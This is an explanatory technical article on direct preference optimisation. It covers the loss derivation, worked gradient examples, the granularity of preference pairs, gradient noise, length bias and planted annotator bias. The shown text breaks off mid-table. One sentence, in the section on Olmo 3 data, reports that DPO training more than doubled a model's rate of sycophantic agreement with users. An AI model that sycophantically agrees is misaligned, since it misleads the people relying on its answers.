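# Granularity of preference pairs in direct preference optimisation

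## How direct preference optimisation learns from a pair

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between texts. Each training example contains a prompt and two completions, one that a person or another model preferred and one that they rejected. Training makes the preferred completion more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate scoring model to human choices, then train the language model by trial and error to write text that scores well.

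In the original experiments, the two completions were whole replies. Researchers have since built pairs that differ in a few edited words, one step of reasoning or a single token, and have also changed how much each token counts in training. "Granularity" covers all of these choices, which is one reason results about it are hard to compare. The effect of each choice on the model follows from how the loss is calculated for one pair.

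### From next-token probabilities to a preference

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens: words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To write, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole completion y after a prompt x is therefore a product:

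π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here π is the model and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of the completion in order. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with one term per token.

A preference pair is a prompt with two completions, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. Take this one:

- Prompt: "Pens cost £2 for a pack of 3. What do 12 pens cost?"
- Preferred: "12 pens make 4 packs, so £8."
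- Rejected: "12 pens make 3 packs, so £6."

If each word, number, comma, full stop and pound sign counts as one token, each completion has ten tokens. The first three ("12", "pens", "make") are the same in both. The fourth is the divergence point, where one completion has "4" and the other has "3". After that, they differ only in the price.

To learn from such a label one needs some account of how choices arise. DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every completion has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge choosing y⁺ over y⁻ depends on the difference between their rewards:

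P(y⁺ chosen over y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the correct pens answer has a reward of 2 and the wrong one a reward of 0, judges pick the correct one about 88% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 100 would give the same 88%, because only the gap matters, and the derivation of DPO depends on this. The label is only a yes or no. As Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DPO gives every pair equal weight however strong the preference behind it, so an answer of £600 would get the same label as £6.

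### The loss and the reference model

RLHF trains a model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, π_ref, which is usually a frozen copy of the model taken at the end of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference. This problem has a known exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the reference probability of each completion by exp(r/β), where r is the completion's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The rescaling factor, Z(x), is a sum over every possible completion, so nobody can compute it in practice.

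Rafailov and colleagues read that solution backwards. If the best model follows from the reward, the reward can be written in terms of the best model:

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both completions in a pair have the same prompt, so when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, Z(x) cancels. What remains is a formula that contains only the model, the reference and β, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the label in the data:

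L = −log σ( β M )

M = log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − log [ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ]

Each bracketed logarithm is the log-ratio of a completion. It is positive if training has made the completion more probable than it was under the reference, and negative if training has made it less probable. M is the margin, the preferred log-ratio minus the rejected one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average of L over all pairs. It needs no separate scoring model, because β times the log-ratio serves as the score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function has an equivalent of this form, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, as long as the reference gives every completion some probability.

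Since the probability of a completion is a product over tokens, its log-ratio is a sum over tokens:

log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] = Σ_t log [ π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens) ]

The label applies to a pair of replies, but training changes a sum of token terms. The sum is unweighted and is not divided by length, and a 500-token reply adds 500 terms to it. Whether the label thereby teaches the model which tokens mattered is disputed.

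The parameter β sets how strongly the model is held to the reference. For the formula to give the label a probability of 90%, βM has to reach about 2.2. At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, this requires a margin of 22, which means that the odds of the preferred completion against the rejected one must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion compared with the reference. At β = 0.5, which they used for summarisation, the odds need to grow by a factor of only 81. A small β thus lets the model move much further from the reference. Spread over two replies of 200 tokens each, a margin of 22 is only 0.055 per token. If the pair consists of two single tokens, the whole margin has to come from one position.

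### One update, with numbers

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change of the parameters changes the loss fastest. For one pair it is:

∇L = −β × σ(−βM) × [ ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) ]

A training step moves against this gradient. The bracket gives the direction, towards parameters that make the preferred completion more probable and the rejected one less. The reference model is frozen and has no gradient, so it affects only the size of the step, through the factor σ(−βM). This factor is one half when the margin is zero. It approaches 1 as the margin becomes more negative, when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, and shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, a margin of −20 gives 0.88 and a margin of +20 gives 0.12. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this factor can make the model degenerate, and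 they print a sample summary that ends up repeating the word "when".

A toy model with invented probabilities can illustrate the pens pair. In this model, every context (the prompt plus the tokens so far) has its own adjustable scores, one for each possible next token. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the total of the results gives the probabilities. Suppose that after "12 pens make" the model gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "3" a probability of 0.4 and all other tokens a combined 0.1. The tokens "packs", the comma, "so", the pound sign and the full stop each have a probability of 0.9 where they occur. The token "8" has a probability of 0.8 after the correct start, and "6" has the same probability after the wrong one. Each of these later positions has just one alternative token.

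At the start of training, the model equals the reference, so every log-ratio is zero. Then M = 0, the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693, and the scaling factor is 0.5. With β = 0.1 and a step size of 10, the multiplier on every push is 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Raising the log-probability of a token with probability p raises its score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Lowering the log-probability does the reverse. "12", "pens" and "make" each follow exactly the same text in both completions, so the changes from the preferred completion cancel those from the rejected one. At the fourth position the context is still the same, but the tokens differ. The score of "4" rises by 0.5, that of "3" falls by 0.5, and all others stay the same. After that, the contexts differ too. The score of "packs" rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.05 after "4" and falls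 by 0.05 after "3", and the scores of later tokens change in the same way.

| Tokens | Preferred, before → after | Log-ratio | Rejected, before → after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12", "pens", "make" | unchanged | 0 | unchanged | 0 |
| "4" or "3" | 0.50 → 0.706 | +0.346 | 0.40 → 0.208 | −0.654 |
| "packs", comma, "so", "£", full stop (each) | 0.90 → 0.909 | +0.010 | 0.90 → 0.891 | −0.010 |
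| "8" or "6" | 0.80 → 0.830 | +0.037 | 0.80 → 0.766 | −0.043 |
| Sum over all ten tokens | | +0.430 | | −0.750 |

The margin is now 0.430 + 0.750 = 1.18. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.636, and the scaling factor for the next step is 0.47. If the three opening tokens together have a probability of 0.2, the probability of the preferred answer has risen from 4.7% to 7.3% and that of the rejected answer has fallen from 3.8% to 1.8%.

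The choice between "4" and "3" accounts for 1.00 of the 1.18. The prices account for 0.08, less than the 0.10 that comes from five tokens that were not in dispute. The prices account for so little because the model already gave them a fairly high probability once the number of packs was stated, and a token's gradient shrinks as its probability p nears 1. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026), a paper on weighting tokens in DPO, gives the size of that gradient with respect to the scores as 2(1 − p).

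Unlike the toy, a real network uses the same parameters for all contexts, so the push against "packs" after "3 " also affects "packs" after "4". Such pushes, which are unrelated to why the judge preferred one answer, make up the gradient noise of a pair.

### What "granularity" can mean

The pens pair has a granularity in three different senses, and a researcher can change any one of them while leaving the others alone.

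Preference pairs can differ in the unit that the label judges. A judge who reads both answers to the end and picks the one with the right price is judging whole responses. The judge could instead look at one step and mark "12 pens make 3 packs" as an error whatever comes after it, or decide only whether "4" or "3" should follow "12 pens make". Finer judgements locate the error more precisely, but a person or model has to find it.

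Pairs also vary in how much of the text differs between the two completions. The pens answers differ at two positions out of ten. If the preferred answer had been "£8. You need 4 packs at £2 each.", the label and the unit judged would be the same, but the two answers would diverge at the first token. Whole-response pairs, in which two complete responses are written independently, usually diverge this early. An edited pair is made by changing a few words of one response to produce the other, and the pens pair could have been made this way. A step pair shares a correct opening and diverges at the next reasoning step or action, for example "12 pens make 4 packs," followed by "so £8." or "so £6." In a single-token pair, the completions are only one token long, such as "4" and "3" after "12 pens make".

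The last sense of granularity concerns which tokens the loss counts. Standard DPO counts all twenty in the pens pair, each with a weight of 1, although the terms for the shared opening cancel. A developer can multiply each token's term by a different weight. Dutulescu and colleagues do this for the rejected completion only, with weights between 0 and 1, so that a harmless "packs" can take a smaller penalty than a wrong "3". If every weight except those on "4" and "3" were zero, the pens pair would give the same gradient as the single-token pair, even though the judge had read whole answers.

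The more common term in the literature is "level". *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token, step, sentence and turn levels, defined by the unit to which the preference label applies. Some of the methods it lists under these levels do not fit that definition.

| Usual name | Unit judged | Where the completions differ | Tokens counted |
|---|---|---|---|
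| Token level | mostly still the whole response | anywhere | all, often with unequal weights |
| Step level | one reasoning step | typically from that step on | those after the shared opening |
| Sentence level | mostly the whole response | anywhere | all, equally |
| Turn level | one reply in a conversation, or a run of replies | in those replies | varies with the method |

The name "sentence level" is misleading, since Liu and colleagues use it for the original DPO, which compares complete responses of any length. The definition fits the token level least well. TIS-DPO, for example, belongs to this level but takes ordinary pairs of whole responses and estimates a weight for each token from the gap between two contrasting models. The preference labels still apply to whole responses, and only the weight given to each token changes. At the step level, methods such as Step-DPO find the first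 wrong step and compare a right and a wrong continuation of the same opening. This changes both the unit being judged and the part of the response where the pair differs, so if such a method beats standard DPO, it is unclear which change helped. At the turn level, if the customer had first asked how many packs to buy, got the right answer, and then asked the price, a pair could hold the first exchange fixed and compare only two replies about the price.

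### Where DPO stands in current training

Lambert dates DPO's wider use to the Zephyr model of October 2023, after a delay while developers worked out that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. Later models, including Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B, also used DPO or a variant of it. Recent published recipes tend to use it as a middle stage. The best documented case is Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages after pretraining: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program or another model scores the answers.

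Their reasoning model's DPO stage used pairs for 200,000 prompts. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B, a capable model, wrote the preferred response and Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker one, wrote the rejected response. The idea, called delta learning, is that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. A test on a development version of the 7B model supports this. The model averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone lowered this to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. In another comparison, with one run per condition, reinforcement learning reached 71.9 straight after fine-tuning and 74.1 with a DPO stage in between. The gains were uneven. On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, the final 7B reasoning model lost two points at the DPO stage, then gained twelve in reinforcement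 learning.

In all three senses these pairs are about as coarse as pairs can be. Two models wrote the responses independently, so they may differ from the first word, and the loss counts every token. The label depends only on which model wrote which response, so nobody has to read either one to assign it. Ettinger and colleagues left the rejected responses unfiltered, so if the small model had correctly worked out that 12 pens cost £8, its answer would still have been labelled as rejected. They were more careful with conversations. The data for their non-reasoning model include 10,000 multi-turn pairs that differ only in the last turn, so that the ranking would not be ambiguous between turns.

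Work published in 2026 using the same data had mixed results. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. DPO on the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs at first made the model less accurate. After its developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the sub-networks, DPO improved response quality and preserved reasoning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO more than doubled the rate at which the 7B model sycophantically agrees with users. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone raised this rate more than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged. Dutulescu and colleagues started with the non-reasoning 7B model before DPO, kept about 209,000 of its English single-turn pairs, and changed only the weights on the rejected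 tokens. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, their version scored 0.97 points higher than standard DPO.

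## Signal and noise in the gradient of a whole-response pair

When DPO trains on two independently written responses, one label covers several hundred tokens. Only some of those tokens influenced the judge's choice, but nearly all of them affect the update. Advocates of finer pairs regard most of this effect as noise. How much harm it does depends on the size of each token's contribution and on whether the unwanted contributions cancel over many pairs.

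### Before, at and after the divergence point

The direction of an update is ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x), and both terms are sums over tokens. What a single token adds is easiest to see from its logit, the score that the model computes for it before turning scores into probabilities. If z_j is the logit of token j in context c, then

log π(a | c) = z_a − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The last term is the normaliser. It is the same for every candidate token in that context.

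Before the divergence point, each token's gradient enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels exactly, as in the pens pair, however long the shared prefix is. This requires the loss to weight the token equally in both completions. Standard DPO does, but a loss that divides each completion's summed log-probability by its length does not. If a 100-token and a 200-token completion share an opening, such a loss weights the shared tokens by 1/100 in one and 1/200 in the other, so half of their gradient from the shorter completion remains.

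At the divergence point the context is still the same, but the preferred completion has token a and the rejected one has token b. The normaliser drops out:

log π(a | c) − log π(b | c) = z_a − z_b

The gradient is +1 on the logit of a, −1 on the logit of b and 0 on all others. In the pens pair, only the logits of "4" and "3" have a nonzero gradient. The other tokens still lose some probability, from 0.10 to 0.086 in total, because softmax rescales the scores to sum to 1. Two tokens after a shared prefix are the smallest case of a cancellation that *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives for whole responses in a simplified model, where the update follows the difference between the features of the two responses.

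After the divergence point, the two completions have different contexts, so their softmax normalisers do not cancel. For a token with probability p, the gradient of its log-probability is 1 − p with respect to its own logit and −p_j with respect to the logit of every other token j. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the gradient's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, is 2(1 − p).

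| Position | Logits with a direct push | L1 norm | Total in the pens pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prefix | none | 0 | 0 |
| Divergence point | two | 2, whatever the probabilities | 2.0 |
| Each later token | all, in that token's context | 2(1 − p) | 2.8 |

The 2.8 comes from ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 and two prices with a probability of 0.8. More than half of the total push falls after the divergence point, even though the choice between "4" and "3" produced 1.00 of the 1.18 by which the margin grew. The small pushes on near-certain tokens hardly change their probabilities, but these pushes add up in longer responses. If both completions continued for 200 tokens at a probability of 0.9, the later tokens would contribute 80 and the divergence point would still contribute 2.

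These figures measure gradients with respect to the logits. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that rescaling a token's logit gradient does not determine the size of its parameter gradient, which also depends on how the network computes the logits. The formula does show which tokens tend to contribute most. A token with a probability of 0.99 has a norm of 0.02, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a norm of 1.8, ninety times as much. Dutulescu and colleagues conclude that the few tokens to which a model assigns low probability dominate the summed gradient of a response, whether or not they explain why a judge preferred that response.

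Surprising tokens are more common early in a response. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, plotted token probabilities in 1,000 samples and found that they rise along the response to as much as 0.9. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports the same steady rise. Shao and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities of three open models with those of their DPO-trained versions, and found the largest differences near the start of a response. They take this as a sign that early tokens matter more for alignment. It may also reflect the gradient formula, which gives smaller gradients to tokens that were already probable.

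The pens pair shows a further problem with later tokens. The rejected answer is "12 pens make 3 packs, so £6." At £2 a pack, three packs cost £6, so the "6" is right given the earlier "3", but DPO still pushes against it. A real network shares its parameters across contexts, and both answers multiply packs by price, so this push probably also affects the "8" after "4 packs". The pair would then weaken in the rejected answer the same skill it strengthens in the chosen one.

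Dutulescu and colleagues show a similar pattern in three rejected responses, printed with the weights that their method gives each token. The method lowers a token's weight if penalising it would work against the preferred responses. The weights tend to be higher where the rejected response departs from the preferred behaviour than on tokens that follow from the error. In one example, the prompt asked for data and no other text, but the response wrapped the data in code-block markers. The opening marker got a high weight and the closing one a lower weight. Three selected examples can illustrate this pattern but can't establish that it is general.

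### The noise argument in the Phi-4 report

The best-known argument that whole-response pairs are noisy comes from Abdin, Aneja and colleagues' *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model. They use the argument to justify training on single-token pairs, which they build by searching for pivotal tokens, those that sharply change the chance of a correct answer.

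Abdin and colleagues start from the premise that correctness often depends on a few tokens. They illustrate this with a solution GPT-4o wrote to a competition mathematics problem, which it solved 31% of the time. After each token of the solution, they sampled 529 new completions and calculated how often these ended correctly. The word "negative" raised the chance of success by at least 0.2, and a later token, "(a)", lowered it by at least 0.2. This is only one problem, and they note that such pivotal tokens are rare in tasks that are very easy or very hard for the model. They searched for them only in questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. The premise suits questions with one checkable answer. If a judge prefers a reply for its warmth or clear organisation, hundreds of tokens may have contributed, in which case a gradient spread over all of them is mostly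 signal.

They next suppose that DPO uses this solution as the preferred response. Many of its tokens had probabilities well below the 0.31 of "negative" but no comparable effect on the outcome. In their view, these tokens add noise that dilutes the signal. Under the formula, they do get larger pushes. Away from the divergence point, the push on "negative" has a norm of 1.38, and the push on an irrelevant token with a probability of 0.1 has a norm of 1.80. That is only about 30% more, so the dilution comes mainly from the number of irrelevant tokens.

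Worse, in their view, DPO would reward "(a)", the token that put the solution at risk. Its probability was only 0.12, which gives a norm of 1.76, so DPO would push harder towards the harmful token than towards the helpful one. They are right about this single pair, but the effect can reverse over many pairs. Suppose, with invented success rates, that 60% of the solutions that reach this point are correct, but only 30% of those that continue with "(a)" are. If the model chooses "(a)" 12% of the time, it appears in 6% of the correct solutions (0.12 × 0.3 / 0.6) and in 21% of the incorrect ones (0.12 × 0.7 / 0.4). DPO on many pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution would therefore push against "(a)" on average.

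This works only if the same model wrote both solutions and the same or a similar choice keeps coming up. If a stronger model wrote all the preferred solutions and tended to choose "(a)", DPO would consistently reward that tendency.

Abdin and colleagues' last premise is that once two texts have moved far apart, comparing their next-token log-probabilities is not very meaningful, and that the signal should come from the first tokens after the divergence. They write that "intuition suggests" this, but they do not test it. DPO compares two sums rather than individual tokens at matching positions. Each sum measures how much more or less probable a complete response has become, so the comparison remains well defined however different the texts are. After the divergence point, however, the cancellation that keeps irrelevant material out of the gradient no longer occurs.

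The first differing tokens do not necessarily contain the signal. If a correct answer begins "£8" and an incorrect one begins "12 pens", they first differ in whether they give the price first, which has no bearing on correctness. The first differing tokens are much more likely to contain the signal when someone has built the pairs to diverge at the decisive choice, as Abdin and colleagues did. Their ablation compares benchmark scores after different training stages, so it cannot show whether lower gradient noise caused the gains.

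### How much of the noise averages out

The main objection to the argument is that noise unrelated to the label has no consistent direction. Training on one pair makes an odd phrase more likely because it appears in the preferred response, but the same phrase may appear in the rejected response of another pair, which makes it less likely. With enough pairs, these effects cancel and only the tendencies that correlate with the label remain.

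A toy model gives a rough idea of how many pairs this takes. Suppose every pair has one informative token that contributes a signal of size a in the right direction. It also has n irrelevant tokens, each of which adds independent noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The noise in one pair then has a standard deviation of s√n. Averaging over N pairs leaves the signal at a and reduces the noise to s√(n/N), so

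signal-to-noise ratio = (a/s) × √(N/n)

With a = s, a ratio of 3 takes 1,800 pairs if there are 200 irrelevant tokens and nine pairs if there is one. These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence understates how many pairs long responses need, because their tokens share a topic and a style. If the noise of any two tokens in a pair has a correlation of 0.05, a 200-token response needs about eleven times as many pairs as it would if the noise were independent.

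| Irrelevant tokens per pair | Pairs for a ratio of 3, independent noise | Pairs for a ratio of 3, correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 180 | 351 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 19,710 |

Even the largest of these figures is small compared with real datasets, such as the roughly 850,000 whole-response pairs that Abdin and colleagues collected for their ordinary DPO stage. But a dataset has to cover many lessons at once. If every lesson needed its own pairs and the noise were independent, 850,000 pairs would be enough for about 470 lessons at 1,800 pairs each, or about 94,000 at nine pairs each. Gradient noise is therefore a more serious problem for rare lessons than for common ones. However, finding the decisive token can take many sampled completions, so 1,800 pairs that nobody has to inspect closely may cost less than nine good single-token pairs.

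Training updates the model after each batch, before it has averaged all the pairs. Dutulescu and colleagues use batches of 128 pairs. In the toy model with independent noise and a = s, this batch size gives a signal-to-noise ratio per step of 0.8 with 200 irrelevant tokens and 11.3 with one. The rest of the averaging happens over successive steps, which works only if each step is small. Repeating the same pairs does not help much, because the same irrelevant tokens recur with the same labels.

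The toy model also omits the scaling factor σ(−βM). At β = 0.1, this factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.1 at a margin of 22, which leaves the pair with little influence on training. Two long replies can reach that margin through tiny changes in the log-probability of every token, even if the decisive token changes no more than the others. Irrelevant tokens can therefore weaken a pair's training signal as well as add noise to it, and a model that memorises the wording of its training pairs can reach a low loss without learning why the judge preferred one reply.

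A direct test would train one model on whole-response, edited, step and single-token pairs about the same questions and compare the variance of the gradients. A literature search found no such measurement. The closest result is from Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), who split the variance of a DPO gradient into two approximate parts in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, one from the direction of the update and one from the scaling factor. They then trained a model on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of whole-response pairs, and recorded how much the size of the gradient varied within nine groups of examples.

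They grouped prompts by complexity, sampling several responses to each prompt and calling it complex if the responses' improbability under another model varied widely. The variance of the gradient norm was 2.7 to 3.2 times as large for the most complex third of prompts as for the simplest third. They also grouped pairs by distinguishability, the gap in quality between the two responses, and the variance was 1.7 to 2.0 times as large in the "high" group as in the "low" group. Elsewhere in the paper, however, low ranks on this measure mean clear preferences, so it is uncertain whether clear or ambiguous pairs had the more variable gradients.

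The experiment confirms that gradient variance differs a good deal between examples, but all were whole-response pairs. The noise argument is also about the direction of gradients, and gradients of equal size can point in completely different directions. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves an upper limit on the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt, and this limit depends partly on response length. Long responses may therefore have larger gradients, but an upper limit cannot show that they do.

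### What more pairs do not remove

Averaging removes only errors that are unrelated to the label. Suppose that each irrelevant token in the toy model also adds a small push b in one unwanted direction, the same in every pair. The average then contains a systematic error of n × b, which does not shrink as the number of pairs N grows. If b is one hundredth of the signal and there are 200 such tokens, the error is twice as large as the signal after a thousand pairs or a million. This gradient bias arises whenever preferred responses share a feature that is not the reason they are better.

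Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, planted such a feature. They took pairs from UltraFeedback and ended every response with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and an ethnic group. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the pairs, with four voting on each pair. On average, the annotators favoured certain names by about 1.0 in log-odds, so they would choose the favoured signature about 73% of the time between two equally good responses. The model signed with either kind of name equally often before training, but after standard DPO the probability of the favoured kind was 0.96.

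The model learned the signature, even though it is only a few tokens at the end of a response, because the signature correlated with the preference label and most of the other text did not. DPO also amplified the annotators' preference. In the exact solution behind DPO, an extra reward of c multiplies the odds of a response by exp(c/β). With c = 1 and β = 0.1, the odds would grow by a factor of about 22,000. The model had reached odds of 24 to 1, well short of that limit.

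Ferrara and colleagues prove that more votes cannot solve this problem. If all annotators lean towards a feature by the same amount, the votes have the same probabilities as they would if the feature really made responses better, so someone has to decide which explanation to accept. Their method, BA-DPO, adds to the loss an adjustable bias term for a feature the developer names in advance. It removed 81 to 95% of the shift on the planted data.

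The bias term disappears if both responses have the feature or neither has it, since the feature then cannot affect the choice. Finer pairs can remove the bias in the data itself. If an editor corrects "3" to "4" and "£6" to "£8" and leaves the signature alone, the name is the same in both responses. By contrast, in the delta-learning pairs of Olmo 3, any systematic difference between the large model's responses and the small model's correlates with the label throughout the dataset. But edited pairs can also introduce biases. If the editor always corrects a mistake by adding a sentence of explanation, the added length correlates with the label too.

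### Length and the sum over tokens

Length is the most thoroughly studied of these biases. Judges often prefer longer responses, so length correlates with the preference label. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that the DPO loss is a second source of length bias, because it sums log-ratios over tokens without dividing by the number of tokens.

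If training has raised the log-ratio of every token by 0.01 for reasons unrelated to quality, a pair with a preferred response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 100 has a margin of 3 − 1 = 2. With the lengths swapped, the margin is −2. Lu and colleagues describe the reward gap as overestimated when the preferred response is longer and underestimated when it is shorter, and they argue that pairs with long preferred responses therefore have too much influence on training. The gradient formula supports only part of this argument, because more tokens add more terms to the gradient, but a larger margin shrinks the factor that scales them. If training has instead lowered most log-ratios, as can happen in likelihood displacement, extra length in the preferred response reduces the margin.

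To test their claim, Lu and colleagues drew two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. In the "long" set the preferred response was always the longer one, and in the "short" set it was always the shorter one. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, on each set and on the full data. They also trained it with their own method, SamPO, which randomly samples tokens from the longer response so that it counts the same number of tokens in both.

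| Training data | Standard DPO, average of five benchmarks | SamPO, average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Preferred response shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| All pairs | 51.97 | 52.81 |

Before this training, the model averaged 49.69. Standard DPO on the "short" set therefore harmed it, most of all on the instruction-following test IFEval, where its score fell from 37.17 to 6.00. SamPO used the same pairs and avoided the collapse, which is good evidence that summing over tokens contributed to it. But the model trained with SamPO only matched its starting level, so there is little sign on these tests that it learned anything useful from the pairs.

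The effect on reply length was less consistent. In a separate comparison on the full data, the 13B model's average reply grew from 262 tokens to 372 under standard DPO and to 339 under SamPO. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 421 tokens before standard DPO and 422 after, so summing over tokens does not always make a model wordier. A smaller model trained on dialogue data averaged 250 tokens per reply with standard DPO and 113 with SamPO. When the same model was trained to summarise posts, SamPO produced longer summaries than standard DPO, at 70 tokens against 54, and its summaries also won more comparisons against the starting model.

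An alternative to sampling is averaging. Lu and colleagues tried a version that averages the log-ratios of each response and then multiplies by the mean length of the two. On the 13B model, it produced replies of 283 tokens but scored slightly lower than standard DPO on the benchmarks. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report, describes plain averaging with β set to 5. For replies of 50 tokens, this gives each token the same weight as β = 0.1 in standard DPO, and tokens in longer replies get less weight. When the two responses differ in length, both sampling and averaging keep a shared prefix from cancelling exactly. This matters little for pairs that diverge at the first word but more for step pairs.

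Shao and colleagues keep the cancellation. They multiply the term for position t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so a shared token has the same weight in both responses. With γ = 0.9, the value in their illustration, the weights of an endless response add up to 10, so the extra tokens of a long response hardly count. Their method beat standard DPO by 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 3.3 to 9.7 points on Arena-Hard, two tests of open-ended replies. The weighting both reduces the influence of length and emphasises early tokens, so the gains do not show which change mattered.

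Correcting the sum also leaves the judges' own preference in the data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews experiments by Park and colleagues, who added an explicit length penalty to DPO. The models wrote shorter replies, but on those replies length still explained 19 to 37% of the variation in DPO's implicit reward (β times the log-ratio) in 11 of 12 settings with a penalty. For standard DPO, the link between length and this reward was weak on data like the training pairs but substantial on the model's own replies, so a check on held-out pairs could miss it. Ferrara and colleagues tested their correction with real annotators and found that it removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality.

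The choice of pair affects both sources of length bias. The two completions in a single-token pair have the same length by construction, so length cannot bias the judge or the sum. Edited pairs come close to this if the edits replace words without adding any. Step pairs offer less protection because standard DPO sums over every token after the shared prefix, and a correct continuation may run for 300 tokens while an incorrect one runs for 50.

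## Whether whole-response labels already teach token-level preferences

If labels on whole responses already taught a model which tokens to prefer, finer pairs would be unnecessary. In principle, whole-response labels can do this, because the probabilities of complete responses determine the probability of every token. In the pens example, the probability of "4" after "12 pens make" is the total probability of all answers that begin "12 pens make 4", divided by the total for all answers that begin "12 pens make". A model with the right probability for every complete answer would therefore also have the right probabilities for "4" and "3", even if no judge had compared those two tokens.

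### The token-level reading of DPO

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single choice. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive the same loss for a model that chooses one token at a time. They describe generating text as a Markov decision process, the standard framework of reinforcement learning. A state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far, an action a is the next token, and the new state s′ is s followed by a. Each action receives a reward r(s, a).

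They assume that a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards, and that judges' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to those sums. Both responses must answer the same prompt and be complete, with no further reward after they end. As in RLHF, the goal is to maximise total reward minus the KL penalty.

Let V(s) be the value of a state, meaning the most that a model can expect to collect from there on, after the penalty. It is zero at the end of a response. The score Q of a token adds up its own reward, a term for how probable the reference model finds it, and the value of the state it leads to:

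Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V(s′)

The best model then has these next-token probabilities:

π*(a | s) = exp( [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ] / β )

Taking the logarithm and putting the first formula into the second gives

β log [ π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The left side is β times the log-ratio of one token. The right side is the token's own reward plus the change in value it causes, which is a natural definition of its credit. When we sum over a response, the intermediate values cancel because the state after one token is the state before the next. This leaves the total reward minus V(x), the value of the prompt. Both responses have the same prompt, so V(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula just as Z(x) did, which gives the ordinary DPO loss.

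The pens pair illustrates this credit. Suppose the only reward is 1, given at the end if the price is correct, and β = 0.5. The reference model picks "4" half the time. It then gets the price right 80% of the time, but never does after any other token. The value of a state before the final reward is 0.5 × log(1 − p + p e²), where p is the reference model's chance of ending correctly from that state.

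| Token | Chance of a correct ending, before → after | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.4 → 0.8 | +0.271 |
| "3" | 0.4 → 0 | −0.634 |
| "8" after "4" | 0.8 → 1 | +0.095 |
| "6" after "3" | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| "packs", comma, "so", "£", full stop | unchanged | 0 |

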